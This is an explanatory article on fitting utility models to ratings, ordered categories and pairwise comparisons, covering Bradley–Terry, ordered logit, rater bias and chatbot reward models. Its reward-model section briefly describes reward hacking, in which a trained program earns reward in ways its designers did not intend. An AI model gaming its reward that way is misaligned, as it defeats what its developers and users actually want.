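# Fitting one utility model to scores, ordered classes and pairwise preferences

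## One utility function and three kinds of label

A utility function gives each option x a number, u(x), with higher numbers for better options. The options might be cars, medical treatments, school essays or a chatbot's answers. Nobody can observe a person's utilities directly, but people can give judgements about the options. A utility model is a utility function whose parameters are fitted to those judgements. Decision analysts use fitted utilities to advise on purchases, market researchers use them to measure tastes, and AI developers use them to train systems toward outputs that people like.

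A person can judge an option by giving it a number, placing it in a ranked category such as "acceptable", or saying that it is better than another option. All three kinds of label can be observations of the same utility function u, although the corresponding statistical problems (regression, ordinal classification and ranking) each have their own literature. Each kind of label has its own observation model, which is the assumed rule, including noise, by which a utility produces the label a person gives. The loss that fitting minimises normally follows from this model.

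*Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical case from decision analysis. A company must buy a car and compares the candidates on buying price, maintenance cost, number of doors, passenger capacity, boot size and safety rating. The utility function turns each attribute into a number between 0 and 1, and an aggregation rule (in the simplest case a weighted sum) combines the six numbers into one score. Because the function works from attributes, it can also score cars that nobody has judged. The company can use the scores to pick the best car, rank them all, or sort them into classes.

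A utility function gives each option one number, which puts all the options in a single order. It therefore cannot represent somebody who consistently prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists the main alternative, a function that takes both options as arguments. Such a function can represent cycles, but it gives no option a value of its own, so it has no obvious link to scores or classes.

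### Three questions to put to a person

A **score** is a numerical rating of how good one option is, which the analyst treats as a real number. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a worker who sees one picture and rates its relevance to an image search for the word "internet".

An **ordered class** is a label from a short ranked list of categories, again for one option. The person sees only the category names, such as the five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* (2024) gives the usual interpretation, which is that the answer reflects an unobserved continuous quantity, and thresholds divide its range into bands, one for each category. Here that quantity is the utility plus some noise, and a threshold is the utility value at which one class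 ends and the next begins.

A **pairwise preference** is a judgement that one of two options is better. In the image example, the worker sees two pictures and picks the more relevant one. Some papers also allow ties, including *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). In a graded comparison, the worker also says how much better the preferred option is, such as "slightly" or "much".

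The line between a score and an ordered class depends partly on the analyst. Suppose a customer gives a product four stars out of five. An analyst who treats the 4 as a score assumes that the step from one star to two is as large as the step from four to five. An analyst who treats it as an ordered class assumes only that more stars are better, and estimates the thresholds from the data. Terminology in the literature is loose. Metz and colleagues, for example, use "rating" both for a mark from 1 to 10 and for a binary mark coded as 1 or −1, though the binary mark could equally be an ordered class with two bands.

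To see how the labels differ, suppose five answers to the same question, A to E, have true utilities 0, 1, 2, 2.5 and 4. Suppose also, for now, that people judge without error, that each score equals the answer's utility, and that the thresholds between "dissatisfied", "acceptable" and "satisfied" are 0.75 and 2.25.

| Answer | True utility | Noise-free score | Noise-free class | One noise-free preference |
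|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | dissatisfied | B over A |
| B | 1 | 1 | acceptable | C over B |
| C | 2 | 2 | acceptable | D over C |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 | satisfied | E over D |
| E | 4 | 4 | satisfied | E over A |

The table lists five of the ten possible pairs among the five answers. The classes hide some gaps in utility and exaggerate others. B and C share a class although they are a full unit apart, while a threshold separates C and D, which are only half a unit apart. In the last column, "D over C" and "E over D" have the same form, although the gap between E and D is three times the gap between D and C.

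### Noise, likelihood and the logistic function

A person who compares the same two things on successive occasions will not always give the same verdict. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on this observation, which is the starting point of *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Noise is the variation in the labels that the utilities do not explain, and an observation model has to specify where the noise enters.

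For a score, the simplest assumption is that the person reports the utility plus a random error. If the error is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1, answer C, which has a utility of 2, gets a score between 1 and 3 about two thirds of the time. For an ordered class, the model adds the error to the utility before applying the thresholds, so an option near a threshold sometimes falls on the wrong side. For a pairwise preference, the model adds the error to the difference between the two utilities.

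To turn a difference into a probability, most of this literature uses the logistic function,

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

an S-shaped curve that equals one half at t = 0, approaches 1 for large positive t and approaches 0 for large negative t. It is symmetric, F(t) = 1 − F(−t), which a comparison needs, since the result should not depend on which option comes first. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability of preferring a to b equal to F(u(a) − u(b)). In the example, people then prefer D to C 62% of the time, B to A 73%, E to D 82%, and E to A 98%. Shah and colleagues also divide the difference by a noise parameter; the larger it is, the closer every comparison comes to a coin toss.

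Noise of the same logistic shape can make an option's most frequent label differ from its noise-free one. Answer C belongs in "acceptable", but with noise of this size it is labelled "satisfied" 44% of the time, "acceptable" 34% and "dissatisfied" 22%. This happens because the middle band is only 1.5 units wide, which is narrow compared with the noise, and C is close to the band's upper edge.

Fitting reverses this reasoning and infers utilities from labels. Suppose ten people compare D with C and seven prefer D. If the utility difference is 0.5, each vote for D has probability 0.62, and the probability of that exact sequence of votes is 0.62⁷ × 0.38³, or about 0.0019. A difference of 2 gives only 0.0007, while a difference of 0.85 gives the highest probability, 0.0022. The **likelihood** is the probability of the observed labels as a function of the unknown utilities, and 0.85 is the maximum-likelihood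 estimate. It is higher than the true difference of 0.5, which is unsurprising with ten votes.

In practice, programs minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so the assumed noise determines the loss. Gaussian noise on scores leads to squared error. Logistic noise on comparisons leads to a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the preference the person expressed. Metz and colleagues use squared error for ratings and cross-entropy for comparisons. A loss can also be chosen without a probability model, as when Bresson and colleagues train on pairs by penalising the utility function whenever the preferred option's utility doesn't exceed the other's by a set margin.

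Shah and colleagues model scores and preferences together by giving each item one hidden quality. A score is a noisy reading of that quality, and a comparison is a noisy reading of the difference between two items' qualities. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extend this idea beyond labels to robots that must infer a reward function (the utility function of a robot's behaviour). They interpret many human actions as noisy choices that favour higher reward. For instance, a person who hits the off switch has chosen "stop here" over "carry on as planned". Each kind of feedback needs its own set of options and its own mapping from those options to robot behaviour, but the reward function stays the same. A program can therefore start with a prior belief about the reward and update it by Bayes' rule on any of this feedback. As the noise approaches zero, each choice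 becomes a constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as the rejected ones. Their catalogue includes comparisons and a reward-or-punish signal but no numerical scores, so it does not by itself cover all the labels in the table above.

### Knowing an order and knowing distances

Error-free preferences over all ten pairs determine only the order of A to E. Utilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 100 would produce the same ten answers as the true ones. This is harmless for somebody who only wants the best answer, but not when the decision involves an average. On the true utilities, a system that gives answer A half the time and answer E half the time averages 2, which is worse than the 2.5 from always giving D. On the distorted utilities, the mixture averages 50 and D has a utility of 0.3, so the mixture wrongly appears better.

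*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) separates two goals. The first is to predict which of two options has the higher true utility, which may not be the one a person picks, because human judgments are noisy. The second is to estimate the utility values themselves. A model can order every pair correctly and still estimate the values badly.

Noise in people's choices helps us estimate the distances between utilities. If people split 62 to 38 over D and C but 82 to 18 over E and D, we can infer that the gap between E and D is larger. We couldn't learn this from perfectly consistent judges, who would choose the same way every time. The inference is only as good as the assumed shape of the noise, and it doesn't determine the zero point because the formula uses only differences in utility.

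### Where the ideas come from

Thurstone showed how to compute distances from inconsistent comparisons. His examples were handwriting specimens and children's drawings, for which no physical unit exists. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and he used the proportion of judgements in favour of one specimen to compute its distance from the other. In his simplest case, two specimens are about one standard deviation of that fluctuation apart when 76% of judgements favour one of them. The origin of the scale is arbitrary, and Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve where Thurstone used the normal one, and in practice the two usually give very similar fits. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces its history.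 Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959, which is why some papers call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields of application.

The standard treatment of ordered categories is a 1980 paper by the statistician Peter McCullagh. He considered two models likely to be the most useful in practice. One of them, the proportional odds model, is the logistic threshold model of the example; Walker and Duncan had used a form of it in 1967. Agresti (1999) points out that its attraction is that the analyst need not assign numbers to the categories. Decision analysts had meanwhile developed multi-attribute utility theory, the source of the practice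 of building one utility from several criteria, as with the company car. Bresson and colleagues cite Peter Fishburn's 1970 book for this theory. Machine-learning researchers later took up similar problems under the name of preference learning. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, in *Preference Learning* (2010), tried to give that field a common vocabulary, with learning to rank at its centre. The two communities developed separately and judge success differently, but Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference Learning and Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, argue that they share the goal of producing decision models that help people choose, classify or rank.

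### Reward models

The most prominent current use of these methods is training AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to define the reward. For a simulated walking robot, researchers can write a formula by hand that rewards staying upright and moving forward, with a penalty for control effort. Nobody has such a formula for a helpful answer, and a poorly designed one can lead to what *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls reward hacking, in which the program earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases the reward on people's judgements. People typically see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a utility model of the system's outputs, called a reward model,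 to these choices, then use reinforcement learning to make outputs with a high predicted utility more frequent. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT language models this way in 2022. Other AI models now supply some of the comparisons, but the fit works the same way. During training, the reward model scores far more outputs than human judges could read, so any error in the fitted utilities can carry over into the behaviour of the finished system.

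## Fitting the utility function to scores and to ordered classes

### Squared error from Gaussian noise

Write sᵢ for the score that somebody gave option xᵢ, and v for the standard deviation of its Gaussian error. The probability density of one score is then

$$p(s_i) = \frac{1}{v\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(s_i-u(x_i))^2}{2v^2}\right).$$

If the errors are independent, the likelihood of n scores is the product of n such terms, and its negative logarithm is

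$$\frac{1}{2v^2}\sum_i (s_i-u(x_i))^2 + n\log v + \text{constant}.$$

The utility function u appears only in the sum, so for any v, the best-fitting u minimizes the sum of squared errors. The best v² is then the mean squared residual, where a residual is the score minus the fitted value. If every option has its own free utility, the estimate for an option is its average score. In a model based on attributes, as with the company car, options share parameters, so a score for one car also helps estimate the utilities of the others.

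Because the errors are squared, a residual of 3 adds nine times as much to the loss as a residual of 1, so a few careless scores can change the fit a lot. If some scores are known to be noisier than others, the same derivation divides each squared error by that score's own v², which gives the noisier scores less weight.

### Raters who use the scale differently

This model treats a 3 from one person as the same evidence as a 3 from another. Suppose a generous rater adds a point to every utility, while a cautious one halves every utility and then adds a point. The generous rater happens to score answer D (utility 2.5) and the cautious one answer E (utility 4). D gets 3.5, E gets 3, and a fit to the pooled scores puts the worse answer first. The usual repair gives each rater j an offset βⱼ and a spread αⱼ:

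$$s_{ij} = \beta_j + \alpha_j\,u(x_i) + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

A quick version is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *ELQA* (2022), a corpus of questions and answers about English, uses these z-scores to compare answers from different systems, because some raters are more generous than others even when they rank the systems alike. The method relies on every rater having seen a similar mix of options. If a rater saw only good answers, their standardised scores would still average zero, so those answers would score too low compared with answers seen by other raters.

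Estimating raters and options together avoids this, provided that some options are scored by more than one rater. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) models a score as the option's true quality, plus the rater's bias, plus noise whose size depends on the rater, and fits all of these by maximum likelihood. A rater who answers at random gets a large noise estimate and so has little influence, so there is no need to decide whom to exclude. The biases must average zero, because otherwise adding a constant to every quality and subtracting it from every bias would leave the fit unchanged.

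A rater with six scores gives a poor estimate of an offset and a worse one of a spread. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, deals with this by shrinkage. The method takes a reward model already trained on pooled preferences, fits a straight line from its outputs to each rater's scores, and pulls that line toward the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j},$$

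where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and Vⱼ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If Vⱼ is three times τ², the rater's own estimate gets a quarter of the weight. Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot replies scored from 0 to 100. The typical (root-mean-square) error on held-out scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the gain came from the offsets, and that part appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs. The share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68.3%, as it had to, because a rising straight line never changes which of two options scores higher. Rater corrections of this kind, applied after training, improve predicted values and leave each rater's ranking alone. Corrections made during the fit can change the ranking,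 as the example of D and E shows.

AI judges need the same treatment. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points. Calibration against essays with human scores removed this offset but not the judges' disagreements about particular essays, and 30 to 100 such essays gave most of the possible improvement. Adding a constant to a judge's scores also cannot undo the compression of the scale that Sunkavalli warns about. These corrections do not carry over reliably to newer versions of a judge, since changing versions shifted scores by up to 133 points.

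A straight line may still be too simple to describe how someone uses a scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers reviewers whose distortions are arbitrary and unknown, and notes that a common response is to keep only each reviewer's ordering of the items. Any increasing distortion leaves that ordering unchanged, but a reviewer who has scored only one item provides no ordering.

### The ends of the scale and the size of its steps

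Most rating scales are bounded. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and people whose impression falls outside the scale give the nearest permitted score. Answer E has a utility of 4, so noise can only lower its score, which averages 3.6. Answer A, with a utility of 0, averages 0.4. A new answer with a utility of 6 would average 3.99, only 0.39 points more than E, although its utility is two units higher. E's scores also have a standard deviation of about 0.6 instead of 1. Among the reasons to distrust methods that assume Gaussian scores, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) list such skewed responses, which arise when people often choose the extremes.

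One remedy is to change the likelihood at the ends of the scale. A score of 4 then means "4 or more" and contributes the probability that utility plus error exceeds 4. The fitted utility of an excellent option can then rise above the top of the scale, although the data do little to determine how far.

The assumption that equal steps on the rating scale are equal steps in utility can fail as well. Suppose five options have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which depend linearly on one attribute, and average ratings of 1, 2.5, 3.5, 4.2 and 4.5. A one-point step in rating then represents a smaller difference in utility at the bottom of the scale than at the top. The best straight line through these ratings leaves residuals of −0.40, +0.23, +0.36, +0.19 and −0.38, which form an arch. An arch or a bowl in a plot of residuals against fitted values is the usual sign that the assumption has failed.

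The sign appears only because the utility function in this example is a straight line. A neural network would fit the curve in the ratings and leave no pattern. It would learn the expected rating, and differences in expected rating are not differences in utility. When utility is a sum of separate criteria, a curved rating scale can also look like an interaction between two of them. Liddell and Kruschke warn in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that there is no sure way to detect such distortions in an analysis that treats the ratings as numbers.

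### The ordered logit model

An ordered-class model drops the assumption of equal steps. Number the classes 1 to K from worst to best, with thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < … < ζ_{K−1} between them. The person's impression is u(x) + ε, with logistic noise ε, and the label is at most k when that impression does not exceed ζₖ. This happens when ε ≤ ζₖ − u(x), so

$$P(\text{class at most } k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - u(x)),$$

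where σ is the usual machine-learning symbol for the logistic function. The probability of class k itself is the difference between two neighbouring terms:

$$P(\text{class } k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - u(x)) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - u(x)),$$

with ζ₀ = −∞ and ζ_K = +∞. This is the ordered logit or proportional odds model. The second name comes from the fact that one extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of clearing every threshold by the same factor, e, or about 2.7.

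Answer E has a utility of 4, and the thresholds are 0.75 and 2.25. The probability of "dissatisfied" is σ(−3.25), or 0.04. The probability of "acceptable" or worse is σ(−1.75), or 0.15, so the probability of "acceptable" alone is 0.11 and the probability of "satisfied" is 0.85.

The likelihood is the product of such probabilities over all labels, and fitting adjusts the utility function and the thresholds together to maximise it. With two classes there is one threshold, and the probability of the better class is σ(u(x) − ζ₁), which is ordinary logistic regression with −ζ₁ as the intercept.

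The **all-threshold loss** is an alternative that asks a yes-or-no question at each threshold: was the label above it or not? Each question gets the loss of a logistic regression, and the total for a label y is

$$\sum_{k<y} -\log\sigma(u(x)-\zeta_k) \;+\; \sum_{k\ge y} -\log\sigma(\zeta_k-u(x)).$$

With two classes, it equals the ordered logit loss. With three or more, the two losses penalize predictions far from the correct class differently, as the figures for answer E show.

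| Label given to E | Ordered logit loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|
| satisfied | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| acceptable | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| dissatisfied | 3.29 | 5.20 |

If the predicted class is two classes away from the label, it violates two thresholds, and the loss penalises both violations. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2014) proves that, with unlimited data, minimising the all-threshold loss with the logistic penalty used here gives class predictions with the smallest possible average absolute error. The same is true of the ordered logit loss. However, the proof assumes that the model can choose its values freely for every option. A single utility function with shared thresholds is more restricted, so the result needs further conditions to hold for it. In practice, the main difference between the two losses is that ordered logit gives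 a probability for each class under an explicit noise model, whereas the all-threshold loss comes from a penalty on mistakes.

Raters can also differ in how they assign ordered classes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each version of a judge's prompt its own thresholds and sharpness (the reciprocal of its noise). A severe judge has high thresholds, and if a judge avoids the extreme classes, its lowest and highest thresholds are far apart. These parameters serve the same purpose as the offset and spread in the model for scores, but they can also describe a judge who is strict only about the top class.

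The model also assumes that an attribute has the same effect at every threshold, which may not be true. For example, a car's safety rating might determine whether a buyer finds the car acceptable but have no effect on whether they find it excellent. Gioia, Kenne Pagui and Salvan (2020), in *Median bias reduction in cumulative link models*, mention versions that let an attribute's effect vary between thresholds, but caution that these can be hard to compute and interpret when there are many attributes. These versions also no longer produce a single utility, which was the purpose of the fit.

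### Keeping thresholds in order, and classes with few labels

If an optimiser lets two thresholds cross, the ordered logit model gives the class between them a negative probability. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid this with a change of variables. The first threshold is a free number, and each later one is the previous threshold plus the exponential of another free number. Since exponentials are positive, the order holds automatically and ordinary gradient descent can do the rest. (Their own experiments apply the thresholds to differences between two options.)

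Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that there is no finite best fit if the model can place every training example inside the band for its label. Once it has done so, doubling all utilities and thresholds keeps every example in its band, moves it further from the edges and lowers the loss, and each further doubling does the same. A large neural network can easily place every example in its band, so they add a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds.

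Unused classes cause a related problem. If no option received the lowest label, the likelihood is highest when the lowest threshold is at minus infinity. If a middle class is empty, the thresholds on either side of it coincide. Neither does much harm to the rest of the model, because merging an unused class with its neighbour leaves the maximum-likelihood estimates of the attribute effects unchanged. But the model will predict that nobody uses the empty class, which may be false.

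A rare class still has a finite threshold, but only a few labels determine it. Among 1,000 labels for options that all have a utility of 0, chance could easily make either two or five "dissatisfied". The lowest threshold would be −6.2 with two and −5.3 with five.

Small samples also exaggerate the attribute effects. Gioia and colleagues simulated three-class data with four attributes. At 50 observations, maximum likelihood overstated the effects by roughly 15% on average, and in 2.8% of the samples it gave infinite or coinciding estimates. At 200 observations, the overstatement was about 3%. Bias corrections nearly removed the overstatement and kept the estimates finite. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (2012) shows that, in the simplest case, the correction amounts to adding half an observation to each end class, so an unused end class need not disappear.

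### Sorted examples in decision analysis

Decision analysts reached much the same model by another route. In their problem, called multiple criteria sorting, a decision maker assigns some familiar options to ordered classes, and the analyst looks for a value function that reproduces the assignments. UTADIS is the classical method. It uses an additive value function,

$$U(a) = \sum_j u_j(g_j(a)),$$

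where gⱼ(a) is option a's performance on criterion j, such as a car's boot size, and uⱼ turns that performance into value. Each uⱼ consists of straight segments between a few breakpoints, so that its shape depends only on its values at those points. U(a) is then linear in the unknown values, and "this car belongs in the middle class" becomes a pair of linear inequalities: U(a) must lie above one threshold and below the next. Sorted examples often contradict each other, so a linear programme chooses the breakpoint values and the thresholds that minimise the total amount by which examples miss their bands. This too is a threshold loss, with a penalty that grows in a straight line and no probability model behind it. The result gives an analyst a curve for each criterion that the decision maker can inspect and dispute, but no estimate of how often people would label a borderline option one way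 or the other.

Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*, adapted the approach to large datasets. They start by requiring each option to have a higher value than every option in the class below, which gives a million inequalities for two neighbouring classes with 1,000 examples each. They average these into one inequality, which requires the mean value of the higher class to exceed that of the lower class by at least d. The number of constraints then depends on the number of classes rather than the number of examples. They maximise d, and so the smallest gap between neighbouring classes, because the middle classes would cancel out in a plain sum of the gaps. With one option per class, (U(a) − U(b)) + (U(b) − U(c)) equals U(a) − U(c), which doesn't depend on U(b). Because the constraints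 apply only to averages, individual options can still be out of order when the class means are in order.

Their full method adds interactions between pairs of criteria and a penalty against overfitting, and sets class boundaries after fitting the values. On nine public datasets, it compared favourably with UTADIS and with a sorting model based on the Choquet integral, which also represents interactions.

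### Number or ordered class for a five-point rating

Pedregosa and colleagues point out that, for a five-point rating, rounding a regression's output to the nearest label is the same as using thresholds fixed at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. In practice, choosing between regression and an ordered-class model means deciding whether to accept those thresholds or estimate them.

Treating ratings as numbers is simpler, because regression needs no extra parameters, works with any software and gives predictions in stars. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) notes that the defence of this practice has been entirely empirical, based on findings that linear and ordered models often give comparable results. For a slider with 100 positions, an ordered model would need 99 thresholds. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) considers ordered models often inappropriate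 in such cases, but often the better choice when there are only a few levels. Fine scales can distinguish options that differ a good deal but would share a coarse label. However, *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (2018), which favours fine scales, concedes that annotators may not have a well-calibrated scale in mind.

One reason to treat ratings as ordered classes is that the digits only name the levels. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, observe that relabeling the levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would lose no information but would change every average. They report broad agreement that researchers should not treat single rating items as numbers, and a continuing dispute about sums of several items. Yet in 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, they counted thirteen uses of linear models for such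 data, ten of ordered threshold models, and far more of simple significance tests.

Treating ratings as numbers can reverse a comparison. Suppose viewers' impressions of one film have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while those of a divisive film have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3, and each viewer gives the nearest permitted star rating. The first film averages 4.0 stars. The second averages only 3.7, because the five-star maximum lowers its high ratings more than the one-star minimum raises its low ones.

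An ordered model does not automatically correct this. The standard version assumes the same noise for every option, so it would need a separate spread for each film. Even then, *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) recounts Bond and Lang's finding that rankings of means from ordered models can be reversed too. When two groups differ in spread, stretching the hidden scale at one end can change which mean is higher, and we cannot determine from the labels which scale is right. Such stretching does not change which median is higher.

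For a single rating with about five levels, the ordered model is the better default. It adds about three parameters and includes something close to the equal-step model as a special case. Pedregosa and colleagues found that a threshold loss designed for squared error beat least squares on seven of nine datasets. Regression remains reasonable for scales with many levels and for a first look at which attributes matter. Both models are quick to fit, and the choice will make little difference if the estimated thresholds are roughly evenly spaced and few ratings are at the ends of the scale.

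### WildReward

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model for chatbots on ordered classes instead of pairs of answers. They took the classes from users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

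An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the follow-ups into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. For example, "You calculated the last step wrong" counts as error correction, and "Thanks, this solves it" counts as explicit satisfaction. The researchers then relabelled about 12,300 neutral cases as positive because they came within two turns of a positive message on a similar topic. They also corrected the labels of 572 cases in which the user had complained about a justified refusal. Finally, they dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 answers in four classes.

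Some labels may reflect gpt-oss-120b's assessment of the answer rather than the user's reaction. When a message was unclear, the labelling instructions allowed the model to judge the answer's quality itself and to label good answers as positive engagement and poor ones as rejection.

For the fit, the reward model estimates P(y > k), the probability that the label y exceeds level k, for k = 1, 2 and 3. The loss is the sum of three logistic-regression losses. This is the all-threshold loss if the three probabilities come from one utility with three thresholds, a point that Peng and colleagues leave open. A single score then comes from

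$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3),$$

which is the expected level, between 1 and 4. Training does not assume equal steps between the levels, but this formula does, because it averages the level numbers. It also compresses the extremes. In the three-class example, the corresponding score rises by 0.60 from answer C (utility 2) to answer E (utility 4), but only by 0.16 from E to an answer with a utility of 6.

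Peng and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter version with eight reward models trained mostly on preference pairs, some with 70 billion parameters. The tests measure how well a model identifies the better answer. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where superficial features such as length and style can mislead, this version scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of the others. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best, and it also trailed the best models on human preferences and on JudgeBench. The models differ in their underlying networks and data as well as their labels, and Peng and colleagues did not train a model on the same conversations with squared error or preference pairs. The scores show that a competitive reward model can be trained on ordered reactions, but not how much the ordinal loss contributed.

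Just 572 corrected refusals made the 4-billion-parameter version much more accurate on requests that a chatbot should refuse, but less accurate on harmless requests that it should answer. Without them, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on the requests it should refuse and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on the harmless ones.

Ordered classes should make scores comparable across different questions, since "explicit satisfaction" is meant to be the same level everywhere. To test this, the researchers took 948 held-out answers with positive or negative reactions and measured how often a reward model scored a positive one above a negative one. WildReward did clearly better than the models trained on pairs, but it had the advantage of being trained on the same collection of conversations, with labels from nearly the same procedure.

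The last experiment used WildReward to train a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B. The chatbot wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for further training. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the pairs. When the chatbot wrote the answers before this further training began, with four per prompt, WildReward raised the average only to 58.6.

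## Fitting the utility function to pairwise preferences

### From noisy utilities to the chance of a preference

Suppose that a person comparing options a and b forms an impression of each, equal to its utility plus a random error, and prefers the one that makes the better impression. The person then prefers a whenever u(a) + εₐ exceeds u(b) + ε_b, which is the same as

$$\varepsilon_b-\varepsilon_a < u(a)-u(b).$$

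The probability of preferring a is therefore the probability that the difference between the two errors is smaller than the difference in utility. Its value for a given difference in utility depends on how the errors are distributed.

Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors. If they are independent and have the same standard deviation v, their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation v√2, so

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{v\sqrt 2}\right),$$

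where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This is the simplest version of Thurstone's model, known as Case V.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ). Write d for u(a) − u(b). If a's error is t, then a wins when b's error is below t + d. Averaging the probability of that event over all values of t, and substituting z = e⁻ᵗ, gives

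$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}e^{-e^{-t}}\,e^{-e^{-(t+d)}}\,dt=\int_0^\infty e^{-z(1+e^{-d})}\,dz=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}=\sigma(d).$$

The logistic curve is wider than the standard normal one, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted both models to the same comparisons and found that dividing the logistic estimates by 1.8 nearly reproduced the normal ones. On this common scale, the normal model gives 61% for D over C, 80% for E over D and 99% for E over A, while Bradley–Terry gives 62%, 82% and 98%. The models differ much only when the options are far apart. When two options are 8 units apart, the worse one wins about once in 3,000 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 200,000 under Thurstone's normal model, so a single careless vote can distort the normal fit much more.

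Both models assume the same noise for every option. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that a beats b is then the probability that a rating drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b. Such a model can represent an answer that half the raters love and half dislike. However, an answer no longer has a single utility unless we average its ratings.

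### Logistic regression on differences

Write wᵢ for the preferred option in comparison i and lᵢ for the rejected one. If the comparisons are independent, the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is

$$\ell(u)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(u(w_i)-u(l_i)\big).$$

In three example comparisons, people preferred D to C, E to D and E to A. At the true utilities, these preferences have probabilities of 0.62, 0.82 and 0.98, and their product is 0.50. The log-likelihood is −(0.47 + 0.20 + 0.02) = −0.69. If the last person had preferred A to E, that comparison alone would have contributed −4.02.

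If the utility is a weighted sum of attributes, u(x) = θᵀx, then u(a) − u(b) = θᵀ(a − b), and the model is a logistic regression on the differences in attributes. Suppose a car's utility falls by 0.3 for each extra €1,000 and rises by 0.01 for each extra litre of boot space. If a car is €2,000 cheaper than its rival but has 100 litres less boot space, the difference in utility is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and the model predicts that 40% of buyers prefer it. Attributes that the two cars share cancel out, so if the cars in every comparison have the same number of doors, the data contain no information about the value of doors.

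The regression has no intercept, because swapping the options must turn a probability p into 1 − p. Analysts sometimes add an intercept to represent a habit of favouring whichever option comes first. The R package *ordBTL* (RDocumentation, 2014) offers this as an "order effect", equivalent to home advantage in sport.

A neural network works the same way. The program runs both options through the network with the same weights, subtracts one output from the other and applies the logistic loss to the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes reward-model training this way. Because the same function scores both options, the trained network can later score a single answer that nobody has compared with another, although the zero of its scale is arbitrary.

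Equivalently, the odds that a beats b are e^{u(a)}/e^{u(b)}, the ratio of two positive numbers. CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* introduces the model this way. This form makes the model's main assumption easier to see, which is that odds multiply along a chain. The odds of D over C are 1.65 and those of E over D are 4.48, so the odds of E over C must be 7.39, a probability of 88%. If people prefer E to C only 70% of the time, no choice of utilities will fit all three pairs.

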